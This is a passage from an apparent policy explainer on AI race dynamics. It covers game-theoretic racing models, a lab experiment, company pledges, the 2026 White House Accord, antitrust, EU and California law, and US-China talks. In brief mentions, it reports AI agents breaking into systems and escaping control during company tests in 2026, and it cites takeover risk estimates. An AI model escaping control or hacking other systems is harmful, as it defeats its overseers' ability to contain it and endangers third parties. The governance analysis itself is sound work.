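If that hazard is below 5% a year, the companies race. Pacing would cut the growth of each company's profits from 10% to 5%, and avoiding the hazard is worth less to them than the lost growth. Between 5% and 10%, racing and pacing are both equilibria. Both companies would rather pace, but a company that slows down while its rival races is safer only briefly and loses its position. Above 10%, perpetual racing is no longer an equilibrium. A company with a narrow lead would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never did, because it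 would give up 10 percentage points of growth to avoid a larger hazard.

In general, the two limits are (1 − *g*) × (*α* − *β*) and (1 − *g*) × *α*, where *g* is the speed of safety progress as a share of full speed, *α* is the rate at which a company's own development raises its profit, and *β* is the rate at which its rival's development lowers that profit.

| Speed of safety progress, as a share of full speed | Only racing | Racing or pacing | Only pacing |
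|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Hazard below 9% a year | 9% to 18% | Above 18% |
| 50% | Below 5% | 5% to 10% | Above 10% |
| 90% | Below 1% | 1% to 2% | Above 2% |

Faster safety progress makes pacing easier because companies have less speed to give up, but it does not guarantee cooperation. If the hazard is zero at the threshold and grows with distance beyond it, racing can remain an equilibrium however fast safety advances. This is because racing companies pull away from a fast-moving threshold only slowly, so the danger builds up late. Patience helps in that case because patient companies care more about the later years, when a race is most dangerous.

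The limits also rise with the profits at stake. If development changed profits ten times as fast, the companies would have a selfish reason to pace only if the hazard exceeded about 4% a month. The AI Futures Project's illustrative figure for development at full speed, a 75% chance of takeover over 18 months, averages between 7% and 8% a month. Companies that believed that figure could agree to pace, but companies that put the risk over the same 18 months at 10%, or about 0.6% a month, would race.

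Pacing also has to begin before safety falls too far behind. In the slower example, with a hazard of 8% and a discount rate of 15% a year, two evenly matched companies would stop and wait if safety needed at most about 2.3 years to catch up. If it needed longer, they would keep racing, because waiting would lose them more than it saved. If one company is ahead when pacing begins, it slows down while its rival races to draw level, which is hard for a company to accept when its investors are paying for a lead.

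The model leaves out several things that matter. In it, safety advances at the same rate whatever the companies do, so moving researchers to alignment, as Anthropic is doing, would achieve nothing. The model also assumes that both companies know where the threshold is and how dangerous it is to cross, while real developers disagree about both. It includes no third company that could overtake the two if they slow down. The model is too pessimistic in assuming that the companies count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if the companies also counted the harm to society.

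### Hidden progress

The analysis so far assumes that each company can see how advanced its rival is. In practice, a developer may use a model internally for months before releasing it, so Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag between building a model and revealing it. Each company holds back until it discovers that the other has cheated, then races from that point on. A cheater can race undetected until the lag ends, and by then its rival cannot catch up.

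A longer lag makes cheating more rewarding. In the slower example, with a hazard of 6% a year, pacing can continue with a lag of up to about two years. If profits, hazard and discount rate all moved ten times as fast, the longest workable lag would be about 11 weeks. Secrecy matters most at moderate hazards, because pacing fails even without a lag below the lower hazard limit and can continue despite any lag above the upper one.

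Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators such as METR could work inside companies and report on unreleased models. They probably understate the need for this. In their analysis, a hidden model does no harm until it is released, but the break-ins of 2026 happened during companies' own tests.

Their earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin*, gives a reason to be cautious about transparency. In its model, a company that stops cannot start again, and each company thinks its rival may be a reckless type that never stops. Fudenberg and Koh find that with little trust, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With moderate trust, the companies may either stop at once or race to disaster. Learning quickly about a rival's decision can then do harm, because each company is tempted to wait for the other to stop first. This problem disappears once companies can detect each other's decisions well enough.

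### Five conditions for cooperation

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, looked for ways to make such games easier. All three then worked at OpenAI. By cooperation they mean that companies keep up an acceptable level of safety, and not that they stop competing. A company cooperates if

*t* × *a* + (1 − *t*) × *b* > *t* × *c* + (1 − *t*) × *d*,

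where *t* is its confidence that its rival will cooperate. The other letters are its results when both cooperate (*a*), when it cooperates alone (*b*), when it takes advantage of a careful rival (*c*) and when neither cooperates (*d*).

Each letter corresponds to one factor. The table starts from the 20% risk in the forum post's game, where a player needs to be 44% confident, and changes one result at a time by 5 points.

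| Factor | Change | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Shared upside | Mutual restraint is worth 5 instead of 0 | 35% |
| Low exposure | Holding back alone gives −21 instead of −26 | 23% |
| Low advantage | Racing against a careful rival gives −15 instead of −10 | 35% |
| Shared downside | A race by both gives −23 instead of −18 | 23% |

The fifth factor, high trust, is the player's actual confidence, which has to exceed the figure in the last column.

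Trust among AI companies looks stronger in 2026 than it did a year or two ago, at least in public. Several of Amodei's rivals have endorsed pacing, and more than 1,300 people signed an open letter asking the US government to support international work on tools for pacing, according to Fudenberg and Koh. But public support is easy to give. In 2018 OpenAI promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first, and to help it instead, yet OpenAI and Anthropic are now close rivals. Anthropic's six-week delay is better evidence of goodwill because Anthropic gave something up by waiting.

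If the companies' leaders are right about AI curing diseases and speeding up growth, their shared upside is large, because a careful industry could still deliver those benefits. Their shared downside is large too, but even the break-ins of 2026 hardly hurt them commercially. A worse accident might lead them to cooperate. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019) gives the example of the nuclear industry, which set up its own inspection body after the Three Mile Island accident.

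The main obstacles to cooperation are exposure, which is what a company could lose by holding back alone, and advantage, which is what it could gain by cheating while others hold back. A company that holds back alone for a few weeks risks little, but in Gan's contest model it has almost no chance of winning if it holds back for years. The leading American companies are so close together that any of them could take the lead by cheating. For this reason, Askell and colleagues expect cooperation to be hardest between close rivals.

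Standards can change both factors. OpenAI notes that when the European Union banned lead solder in electronics, manufacturers that complied had little to fear from those that didn't, because violators could not sell there. AI has few such standards so far. This evidence suggests that AI companies have good reasons to want restraint but weak protection against a rival that cheats.

Rivals are more likely to cooperate if they deal with each other repeatedly, because each company can reward restraint and punish cheating later. This works only if companies can see what their rivals did. It would also fail if one sudden advance could put a company permanently ahead, because the others could no longer punish it.

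### Whether there is a finish line

Arbel and Tokson doubt that anyone can get permanently ahead. The race to the Moon ended when someone landed there, but AI has no equivalent endpoint, and rivals soon learn the leader's methods. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, it kept its methods secret, but the release showed competitors that the approach worked. DeepSeek had its own reasoning model four months later. Companies also train models on their rivals' outputs. Anthropic says three Chinese developers used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models.

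If leads are this short, a company or country has less to lose by slowing down and less to gain by cheating. Policymakers may also be creating the contest they fear. Arbel and Tokson argue that each country sees the other's spending as a threat and spends more in response.

The strongest reply is that AI could recursively improve itself. Arbel and Tokson answer that a durable lead would require exponential growth, while technologies normally run into diminishing returns and shortages of chips and electricity. But even a temporary lead can matter. If AI made as much progress in three months as it now makes in a year, a three-month lead would be worth what a year's lead is worth today, perhaps enough to disable a rival's computers. If Amodei is right that self-improvement has already begun, copying in 2024 is limited evidence about the next few years.

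Companies could still race without a finish line. Askell and colleagues describe a perpetual race in which companies hurry to stay ahead of one another rather than to reach a goal. Such a race would give them more chances to build trust, but they could never safely relax.

### A race in the laboratory

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such a contest. They recruited 471 people online and analyzed the choices of 338. Participants played in pairs, each person acting as a company. In every round they chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and usually earned more points. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. Whoever was further ahead at the end won 100 points,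 worth £2.

A winner who had made unsafe choices risked a setback that wiped out all their points from the race. The probability of a setback rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which they had chosen the unsafe option, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

| Maximum risk of a setback | Participants analyzed | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64% |
| 60% | 105 | 56% |
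| 90% | 136 | 56% |

Both predictions the researchers registered in advance failed. People facing a maximum risk of 90% were no more careful than those facing 60%, and people who took more risks in a separate gambling task did not choose unsafe development more often. The group with a 10% risk, which the researchers added later, was somewhat less careful.

The scoring may explain why risk mattered so little, since a small amount of unsafe play could greatly raise a player's expected score in every group. Suppose a game lasts nine rounds and one player always chooses safe. If the second player does too, they share the prize and each earns 59 points. If the second player makes one unsafe move, that player wins the whole prize with only a 10% chance of a setback, even in the riskiest group, and can expect about 99 points.

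The clearest pattern was imitation. After a rival's unsafe move, the odds that a participant would choose unsafe in the next round more than doubled. The effect of falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is less certain. After both players had chosen safe, each step a player was ahead went with about 25% lower odds of an unsafe choice, so players who were behind took more risks. But this result was barely significant in one analysis (*p* = 0.048) and not significant in another (*p* = 0.113). After rounds in which a player had chosen unsafe, players who were ahead chose unsafe slightly more often, if anything. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their predictions had failed, and they warn against reading them as cause and effect.

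The experiment resembles a race to sell a faulty product more than a race that could end in catastrophe, because a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risks. A danger to both players might have made them more careful, or it might have made each less willing to pay for safety that would also protect the other. The players were anonymous, risked a few pounds, and could not talk or sign a contract. AI companies can do both, but they also answer to investors with billions at stake.

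Imitation probably transfers best, since it is also common in experiments with repeated prisoner's dilemmas. The players, however, saw their rival's move as soon as each round ended. A company cannot copy restraint it cannot see, and it may react to a rumored breakthrough that never happened. Governments resemble the players even less than companies do. Roussel and colleagues concede that a country is not a single player, because its leaders are also competing at home. An American president who faces an election within four years may race even when pausing would serve the country's long-term interest.

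## Commitments among companies and laws that bind them

A developer willing to hold back if its rivals do needs some assurance that they will. Companies and governments have tried to provide that assurance in several ways, which the table lists roughly from least to most binding.

| Mechanism | Who checks | What a breach costs |
|---|---|---|
| Setting an example | Nobody | Reputation |
| OpenAI's promise to help a rival (2018) | OpenAI | Reputation |
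| Seoul commitments (2024) | Nobody officially | Reputation |
| White House Accord (2026) | Each company's own staff, auditor and board | No penalty |
| Embedded evaluators | Outside experts working inside the company | Bad publicity, unless a government adds penalties |
| California's SB 53 | The state's attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation |
| The EU's AI Act | The European Commission | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and possible loss of the European market |

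### The race to the top

Amodei calls Anthropic's strategy a "race to the top". The company tries to show that careful development can succeed commercially, so that market pressure leads rivals to copy its approach. It publishes safety techniques that others can adopt and uses its reputation to attract staff. When recruits join because of a particular practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

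Some of the history fits this account. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy that tied its safeguards to its models' dangerous abilities. OpenAI published a similar policy that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. But the British government was also asking companies for such policies at the time, so Anthropic's example may not have been the main cause.

Companies can also copy each other's weaker standards. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote into its policy that it might relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable ones. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to pause training whenever its models' abilities outran its safety measures, but in February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. It argued that if a careful developer stopped alone, less careful ones would set the pace. The change did not appear to deter investors from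 its record stock market listing nine months later.

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organized a statement in November that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that the main complaint is that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organizers also cited the February decision. More than 1,000 people signed within a week, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The signers ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists, two groups unlikely to agree on what a safe company would do instead.

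Amodei admits that the strategy involves a tension, because a leading company has more influence over the others but also speeds up the whole field by staying ahead. Mowshowitz thinks this trade-off is a bad one, because he considers even Anthropic's standards far too low and because a company in second place can also set an example. In Gan's contest model, a third racing company raises the risk of catastrophe from 53% to 75%, so the example it sets would have to lower the risk by more than 22 percentage points for its presence to reduce risk overall. Nobody can observe how the other companies would have behaved without Anthropic.

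Anthropic's recent steps are a better test than its statements because they involve a sacrifice. According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, the company has delayed its next model and paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, which has pushed back some launches. If the race to the top works as Amodei describes, other companies should soon do something similar.

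### Pledges

OpenAI's 2018 promise to help a safety-conscious rival that came close to AGI is unusually generous. OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements, but suggested as a typical trigger that the rival have "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". OpenAI would decide for itself whether the odds were that good and whether the rival shared its values, so it could avoid ever helping a rival without formally breaking the promise.

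Companies made a more concrete pledge at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen developers, including Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and China's Zhipu AI, promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each company would state what level of risk it considered intolerable, and would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risk below that level. Four more companies signed later.

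The record is mixed. In 2025 METR counted 12 companies with published frameworks. xAI had only a draft ready for the Paris deadline and then missed its own date for the final version. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, weeks before it published a safety report. Time reported that 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its commitments, and Google said it was keeping them. Neither company faced a penalty. Each signatory also chooses its own limit, so a company can tolerate a great deal of risk and still honor the pledge. The pledge did at least produce documents that outsiders can compare with the companies' conduct.

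### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Five of the companies develop AI models (Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI), and Nvidia makes AI chips. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that each company should set up:

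1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how well aligned they are, during both training and use. They cover risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and should keep models from hacking other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator from outside assesses the controls.
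4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. Basu reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". His adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Amodei called the accord only "a start".

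The fourth layer could make a difference. OpenAI's executives reportedly ignored warnings before the break-ins, and executives will find that harder to do if auditors report directly to board members. But the companies don't have to publish the audit results, so the public may never learn that one of them failed.

The accord also sets no limit on speed, and Gan concludes that it will not slow the race. In his model, racing companies accept another month of delay only if it cuts the hazard by at least 8.3 points. Audits change none of the incentives behind that figure. The contest for the commercial prize accounts for 7.5 of the points, the danger that each company imposes on its rivals for 0.5, and the longer wait for profits for 0.25.

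Audits could still lead companies to do more safety work. Gan's equations imply that if every company raised its safety share of computing power to 25% and kept its original pace, the risk of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 46%. In a race, the risk falls only to 54%, because the companies respond by raising capability research from 50% to 75% of their computing power. With the same safety share and a common rule on research, the risk would be 4%. Gan probably overstates the response, since the companies in his model ignore the revenue they lose by leaving no computing power for customers. Even if the accord's four layers became law, each company would still choose its own speed.

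Gan thinks a voluntary pledge on speed would fail too, because each company would gain by breaking it. In Gan's model, each company chooses one research share for the whole takeoff, so the others can't punish a cheater by speeding up again. Fudenberg and Koh are more hopeful because the companies in their model can react to each other. Real companies can also speed up in response to cheating, if they find out about it in time.

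### Embedded evaluators

Companies could learn whether their rivals keep their safety commitments from evaluators who work inside those rivals. Under Amodei's proposal, every frontier developer would give a team from an organization such as METR ongoing access similar to an employee's. The team would check that the company keeps its commitments, report incidents, and examine both the finished models and how the company trains them. An ordinary tester receives a model shortly before its release and cannot know what the company has been doing with it internally for months. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this kind of access in September and has begun working with them.

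Amodei cites banking as a precedent, where government supervisors work alongside a bank's employees. Karpf objects that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. In 2018, for example, after scandals at Wells Fargo that included millions of fake accounts, the Federal Reserve barred the bank from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017, and it kept the limit until 2025. An evaluator at an AI company can report a problem but cannot limit the company's growth, and a company that invited the evaluator in voluntarily can ask it to leave.

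Access and legal powers are not always enough either. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, its supervisors had 31 unresolved findings against it. The Federal Reserve's own review found that they had not done enough to make the bank fix its problems. AI evaluators would probably find it harder to insist on changes, because they have no agreed measure of how likely a model is to escape control, as bank supervisors do for capital and losses.

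### Why competition law can forbid a slowdown

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US competition law, forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. An agreement to slow AI development resembles a cartel because rivals promise each other not to improve their products as fast as they could, and customers wait longer for better ones. Developers who slow down together therefore risk violating the Act, even though they could achieve much more than a single company that slows down on its own, which is legal under Section 1 but has little effect.

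Amodei wrote in September that companies would need a narrow waiver for certain conversations about safety. Two days later Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for one, and the next day OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. On September 18 four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI business, over an alleged agreement to slow down. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs rely almost entirely on such public statements and describe the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". The plaintiffs do not claim that the safety concerns are fake. They want an injunction and triple damages. If a slowdown cost customers $2 billion, the companies could owe $6 billion.

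The plaintiffs still have to prove that the companies made an agreement, and saying that everyone should slow down is not yet one. If they succeed, good intentions may be a weak defense. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down a ban on competitive bidding among engineers, who had argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The court held that companies cannot defend a restraint by arguing that competition itself is harmful.

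There are good reasons to be suspicious of cooperation among rival companies. In 1969 the US government accused the major carmakers of using a joint research program to delay pollution controls for years, and they settled the case by agreeing to stop. A pact among AI companies to work on alignment could likewise become a way to avoid competing.

Some cooperation carries less legal risk. Gan points to government guidance under which courts weigh the benefits and harms of qualifying joint research and standard-setting instead of condemning them automatically. He suggests treating safety standards and limits on research speed differently from agreements on prices or output. But a law firm he cites says that even the accord's regular meetings may raise antitrust concerns.

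US officials have so far shown little interest in a waiver. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* reports that the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division wants the United States to be an AI giant, but not through unlawful collaboration. Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026) reports that in March the White House official Ryan Baasch urged antitrust enforcers to be wary of intervening in AI. His reason was that at least five leading developers kept overtaking one another, so it would not apply to an agreement to stop doing so.

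A law requiring companies to slow down would avoid the antitrust problem, because companies that obey a statute are not forming a cartel. US law also generally lets competitors lobby together for such a statute.

### Laws already in force

The EU's AI Act is the strictest existing AI law. It requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their access to the European market and impose fines, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026).

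The break-ins of 2026 are an early test of the act. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. But The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026) explains that the act exempts some research, and that some lawyers argue this exemption covers the companies' model tests. If they are right, the act has a serious gap, because an AI system can escape before its developer releases it.

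California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, restricts companies much less. A large developer must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. It must also send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from its internal use of models, and it may not punish employees who raise concerns about such risks.

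SB 53 turns a pledge like those made in Seoul into a legal duty, since a company that breaks its own framework breaks the law. But the company writes the framework and can weaken it later if it publishes its reasons. The penalties are also small, at most $1 million per violation, which a company with annual revenue of $50 billion earns in about ten minutes. The maximum European fine for the same company would be $1.5 billion.

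Neither law limits how fast companies improve their models, but both help with pacing because a government can't enforce such a limit on models it knows nothing about.

### Amodei's three versions of a federal law

Anthropic has proposed stricter national rules, but their strictness has varied. In June 2026 Amodei argued that Trump's executive order on AI should go further and require testing for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* goes beyond the transparency that California and New York already require by adding regular risk reports and independent evaluation. According to The Decoder, developers would publish a risk report at least every six months and face civil penalties for false statements, and the government could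 block risky models. Evaluators could have no financial ties to the developer, and a system for rating and assigning them would prevent companies from choosing the most lenient one.

In October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already in Congress. Evaluators would not have needed a license. To block a model, the government would have had to convince a court that a catastrophe was imminent, which may be impossible until it is too late to act. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

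Amodei's five principles of November are much stricter:

- **Risk assessment.** A company would assess the risks each time it began to train a new frontier model or use it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- **Testing.** Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models. The government could block training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable, under a defined procedure meant to prevent arbitrary decisions.
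- **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier developer would have to admit them.
- **A speed limit.** A much more capable new model could not help to improve later ones for 60 to 90 days, and an agency could lengthen the wait substantially.
- **Pacing.** The government would block models that crossed set thresholds of capability without matching gains in safety and security.

Lifland supports the first three principles. He expects bitter disputes over what counts as an unacceptable risk, because nobody can measure the risk well, but he would still rather the government decide than the companies. He doubts the fifth for a similar reason and prefers limits on the computing power companies use for AI research.

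The speed limit is the only principle that slows a company whose models pass every test. Häggström optimistically assumes that six more generations of Claude will come between the takeoff of self-improvement and AI reaching the critical level. Over those six generations, Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait would total 12 weeks, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months. These totals are upper limits on the delay, because researchers can keep working with the previous model while they wait. Lifland's estimates put the delay from the longer wait at only a few months.

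State law is also in dispute. In March the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws it called "cumbersome", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House National AI Policy Framework Calls for Preempting State Laws* (2026). Amodei now wants federal law mainly to set a minimum that states can exceed. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they comply with the new rules. Mowshowitz agrees on both points. Liability alone would be a weak deterrent to catastrophe, because nobody could collect damages after an extinction, and a company can't pay out more than it owns.

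### A legal ban

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would go further than any pacing plan. It would outlaw superintelligence and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The magazine Reason argues in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) that the bill would apply to systems already in use.

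If lawmakers who want such a ban define the precursors broadly, they outlaw useful products, but with a narrow definition a company may cross the line before anyone notices. In November Casar prioritized a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement. Amodei points out that recursive self-improvement is a matter of degree, since AI companies have for years used models for routine tasks such as writing code to filter data. Lawmakers would therefore still have to decide how much AI help to allow.

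Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) says this makes strong AI legislation much more likely, but Trump would still have to sign it.

### Whether the rules protect incumbents

Critics accuse companies that ask for regulation of regulatory capture, or shaping the rules to suit themselves. In 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of doing this through "fear-mongering". The economic argument is that much of the cost of complying is the same for large and small companies. If tests, audits and reports cost $50 million a year, a developer with revenue of $50 billion spends 0.1% of it on them, while one with revenue of $100 million spends half.

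The usual reply is to exempt small companies. SB 53 applies its main duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Amodei's plan covers only companies at or near the frontier. Such exemptions protect most start-ups, but not a challenger that has just reached the frontier. In the example above, a company with revenue of $500 million would still spend a tenth of it on compliance.

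Limits on the speed of AI development can favor either the leader or its challengers. If every company must advance at the same pace, the leader stays in front. Amodei's waiting period could instead help challengers, because it applies to a company that has built a much more capable model and gives its rivals time to catch up. While Anthropic remains in the lead, it would lose more from such a rule than most of its competitors.

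The leaked bill is the critics' best evidence, because the proposal Anthropic circulated privately was weaker than what it had advocated in public. But weak rules do little to keep competitors out. The bill better supports a different complaint. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the AI industry should be allowed to regulate itself. Companies that help write the rules can make them easy to meet, and such rules would give the public little protection even if they applied equally to every developer.

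## Agreements between governments

An American law that slows every American company does not slow Chinese ones. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argued that a moratorium in one country alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China", as Roussel and colleagues report. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) builds on the AI Futures Project's estimate that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted. Catching up would take twice as long as the six-month lead in Gan's model because the follower initially makes 81% of its progress by copying the leader, and has less and less to copy once the leader halts. After that year, the leader must resume development or fall behind.

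National rules that ignore the rival can raise the overall risk of a catastrophe. In Gan's simulation, a limit on monthly risk lowers the chance that the leader's own AI causes a catastrophe from 75% to 65%. But the leader slows down most in the last and most dangerous stage, when a follower that is still racing can catch up. The chance of a catastrophe in either country therefore rises from 80% to 97%. The common rule in Gan's contest model, which stretched the takeoff to 69 months, would let the rival overtake after about 14 months.

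| Policy | Chance of catastrophe in either country |
|---|---|
| Both countries race | 80% |
| The leader alone pauses for 12 months | 29% |
| Both pause for 12 months | 27% |
| Both pause for 24 months | 7% |
| Both pause for 36 months | 2.3% |

In the first year, a joint pause is hardly safer than a pause by the leading country alone, but the two countries can keep up a joint pause for much longer. This comparison assumes that whichever country finishes first can end the danger from the other's AI. If both programs run to completion instead, a 24-month joint pause still leaves a 79% risk.

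### What an agreement has to specify

Governments would first have to decide what to limit. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes the NATO countries and China cap the computing power anyone may use to train a model. Developers can still make progress under such a cap by improving their data and algorithms.

The agreement would also have to state who may inspect what, and what happens after a breach. Finke assumes that no country can switch off another's chips, so a violator would mainly lose its reputation. Other countries could also respond with sanctions, a return to racing, or sabotage.

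Finally, governments need to know how the limits end. None of the arms-control and environmental treaties Finke reviewed states what success would look like. They mostly explain how a dissatisfied country can leave. Finke recommends a fixed period, during which a new organization works out the conditions for raising the cap. A country could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, about as long as the fastest frontier data center took to build.

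### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

Governments have discussed AI at four large summits without agreeing on a binding limit. Britain hosted the first, the AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration warning of "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The summit led to the international safety report by Bengio and colleagues.

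In Seoul in May 2024, companies made pledges on safety frameworks, and ten countries and the EU agreed to link their AI safety institutes. But the governments now listed innovation and inclusiveness as goals alongside safety. France named the next meeting, in February 2025, the AI Action Summit and used it to promote investment. US Vice President JD Vance told the delegates that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety". China signed the final declaration, but the United States and Britain refused to sign.

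India's AI Impact Summit in February 2026 focused on access to AI and economic development. More than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed its declaration, but the commitments were voluntary, and the American delegation rejected global governance of AI. The summits had moved from treating safety as a condition of AI's benefits to treating it as one topic among many, and sometimes as an obstacle.

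### The hotline and the Manchester Compact

The break-ins of 2026 made AI safety a diplomatic issue again. On September 25, during a state visit by Xi Jinping, the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The two governments' announcements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), match except that the White House uses President Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

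Before Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the countries to exchange methods for testing models before release. Afterwards he said the two had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That goes further than a 2024 understanding between Xi and President Biden, which covered only the use of nuclear weapons.

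The dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that neither government has said who will staff the channel or what should follow an alert. Such a channel could still prevent a war. If American AI agents escaped control and attacked Chinese power stations, a quick warning might keep China from mistaking the accident for a deliberate attack.

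British Prime Minister Andy Burnham has proposed a wider agreement, the Manchester Compact, under which people could always intervene in advanced AI systems, developers would report incidents, and independent experts would check safety, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). Burnham is seeking this agreement before passing a British AI law, Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports. The G20, a group of major economies, includes both the United States and China, but it works by consensus and can't force its members to comply.

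The timing is also a problem, because G20 leaders will not meet in Manchester until November 27 and 28, 2027 (Cabinet Office, *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit*, 2026). By then, the six to twelve months in which Amodei feared that a swarm of agents could take over the internet will have passed.

### The dispute over distillation

Less than three weeks before the hotline agreement, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, 2026). According to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), Chinese officials had defended distillation in July as a standard technique. One American official called it the main reason for China's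 progress, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

The dispute is a bad sign for a treaty that relies on good faith. The two governments disagree about whether distillation is wrong and how much it matters. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of service forbid using their models to build competitors, but no treaty does. An agreement on AI would therefore need exact definitions, or each side might keep doing something the other considered cheating. Still, the dispute did not prevent the hotline agreement, probably because a hotline works even between governments that distrust each other.

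### Four designs

Researchers and executives have proposed more ambitious arrangements. The AI Futures Project's Plan A, which Gan summarizes, would have the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause frontier development in 2035 and restart it in 2040. MIRI's draft treaty follows Yudkowsky and Soares's call for a ban on superintelligence. Amodei would have the democracies coordinate before seeking an agreement with China. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's AI chief, relies on the threat of sabotage.

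| Design | What it limits | Who checks | What discourages cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | Frontier development, for five years | Inspectors who count chips and audit data centers | The other country can resume development |
| MIRI's ban | Large training runs and research on better methods | An international body that monitors AI chips | Sanctions and, as a last resort, force |
| Amodei's sequence | The pace of companies in democracies, then in China too | Embedded evaluators, then international verification | Export controls help democracies keep their lead |
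| Sabotage | Any attempt to dominate the world with AI | Intelligence agencies | Rivals can disable the project |

MIRI's draft is the strictest. It would forbid training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. Owners would have to register any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At typical efficiency, 16 of these chips would need about five years to reach the training limit.

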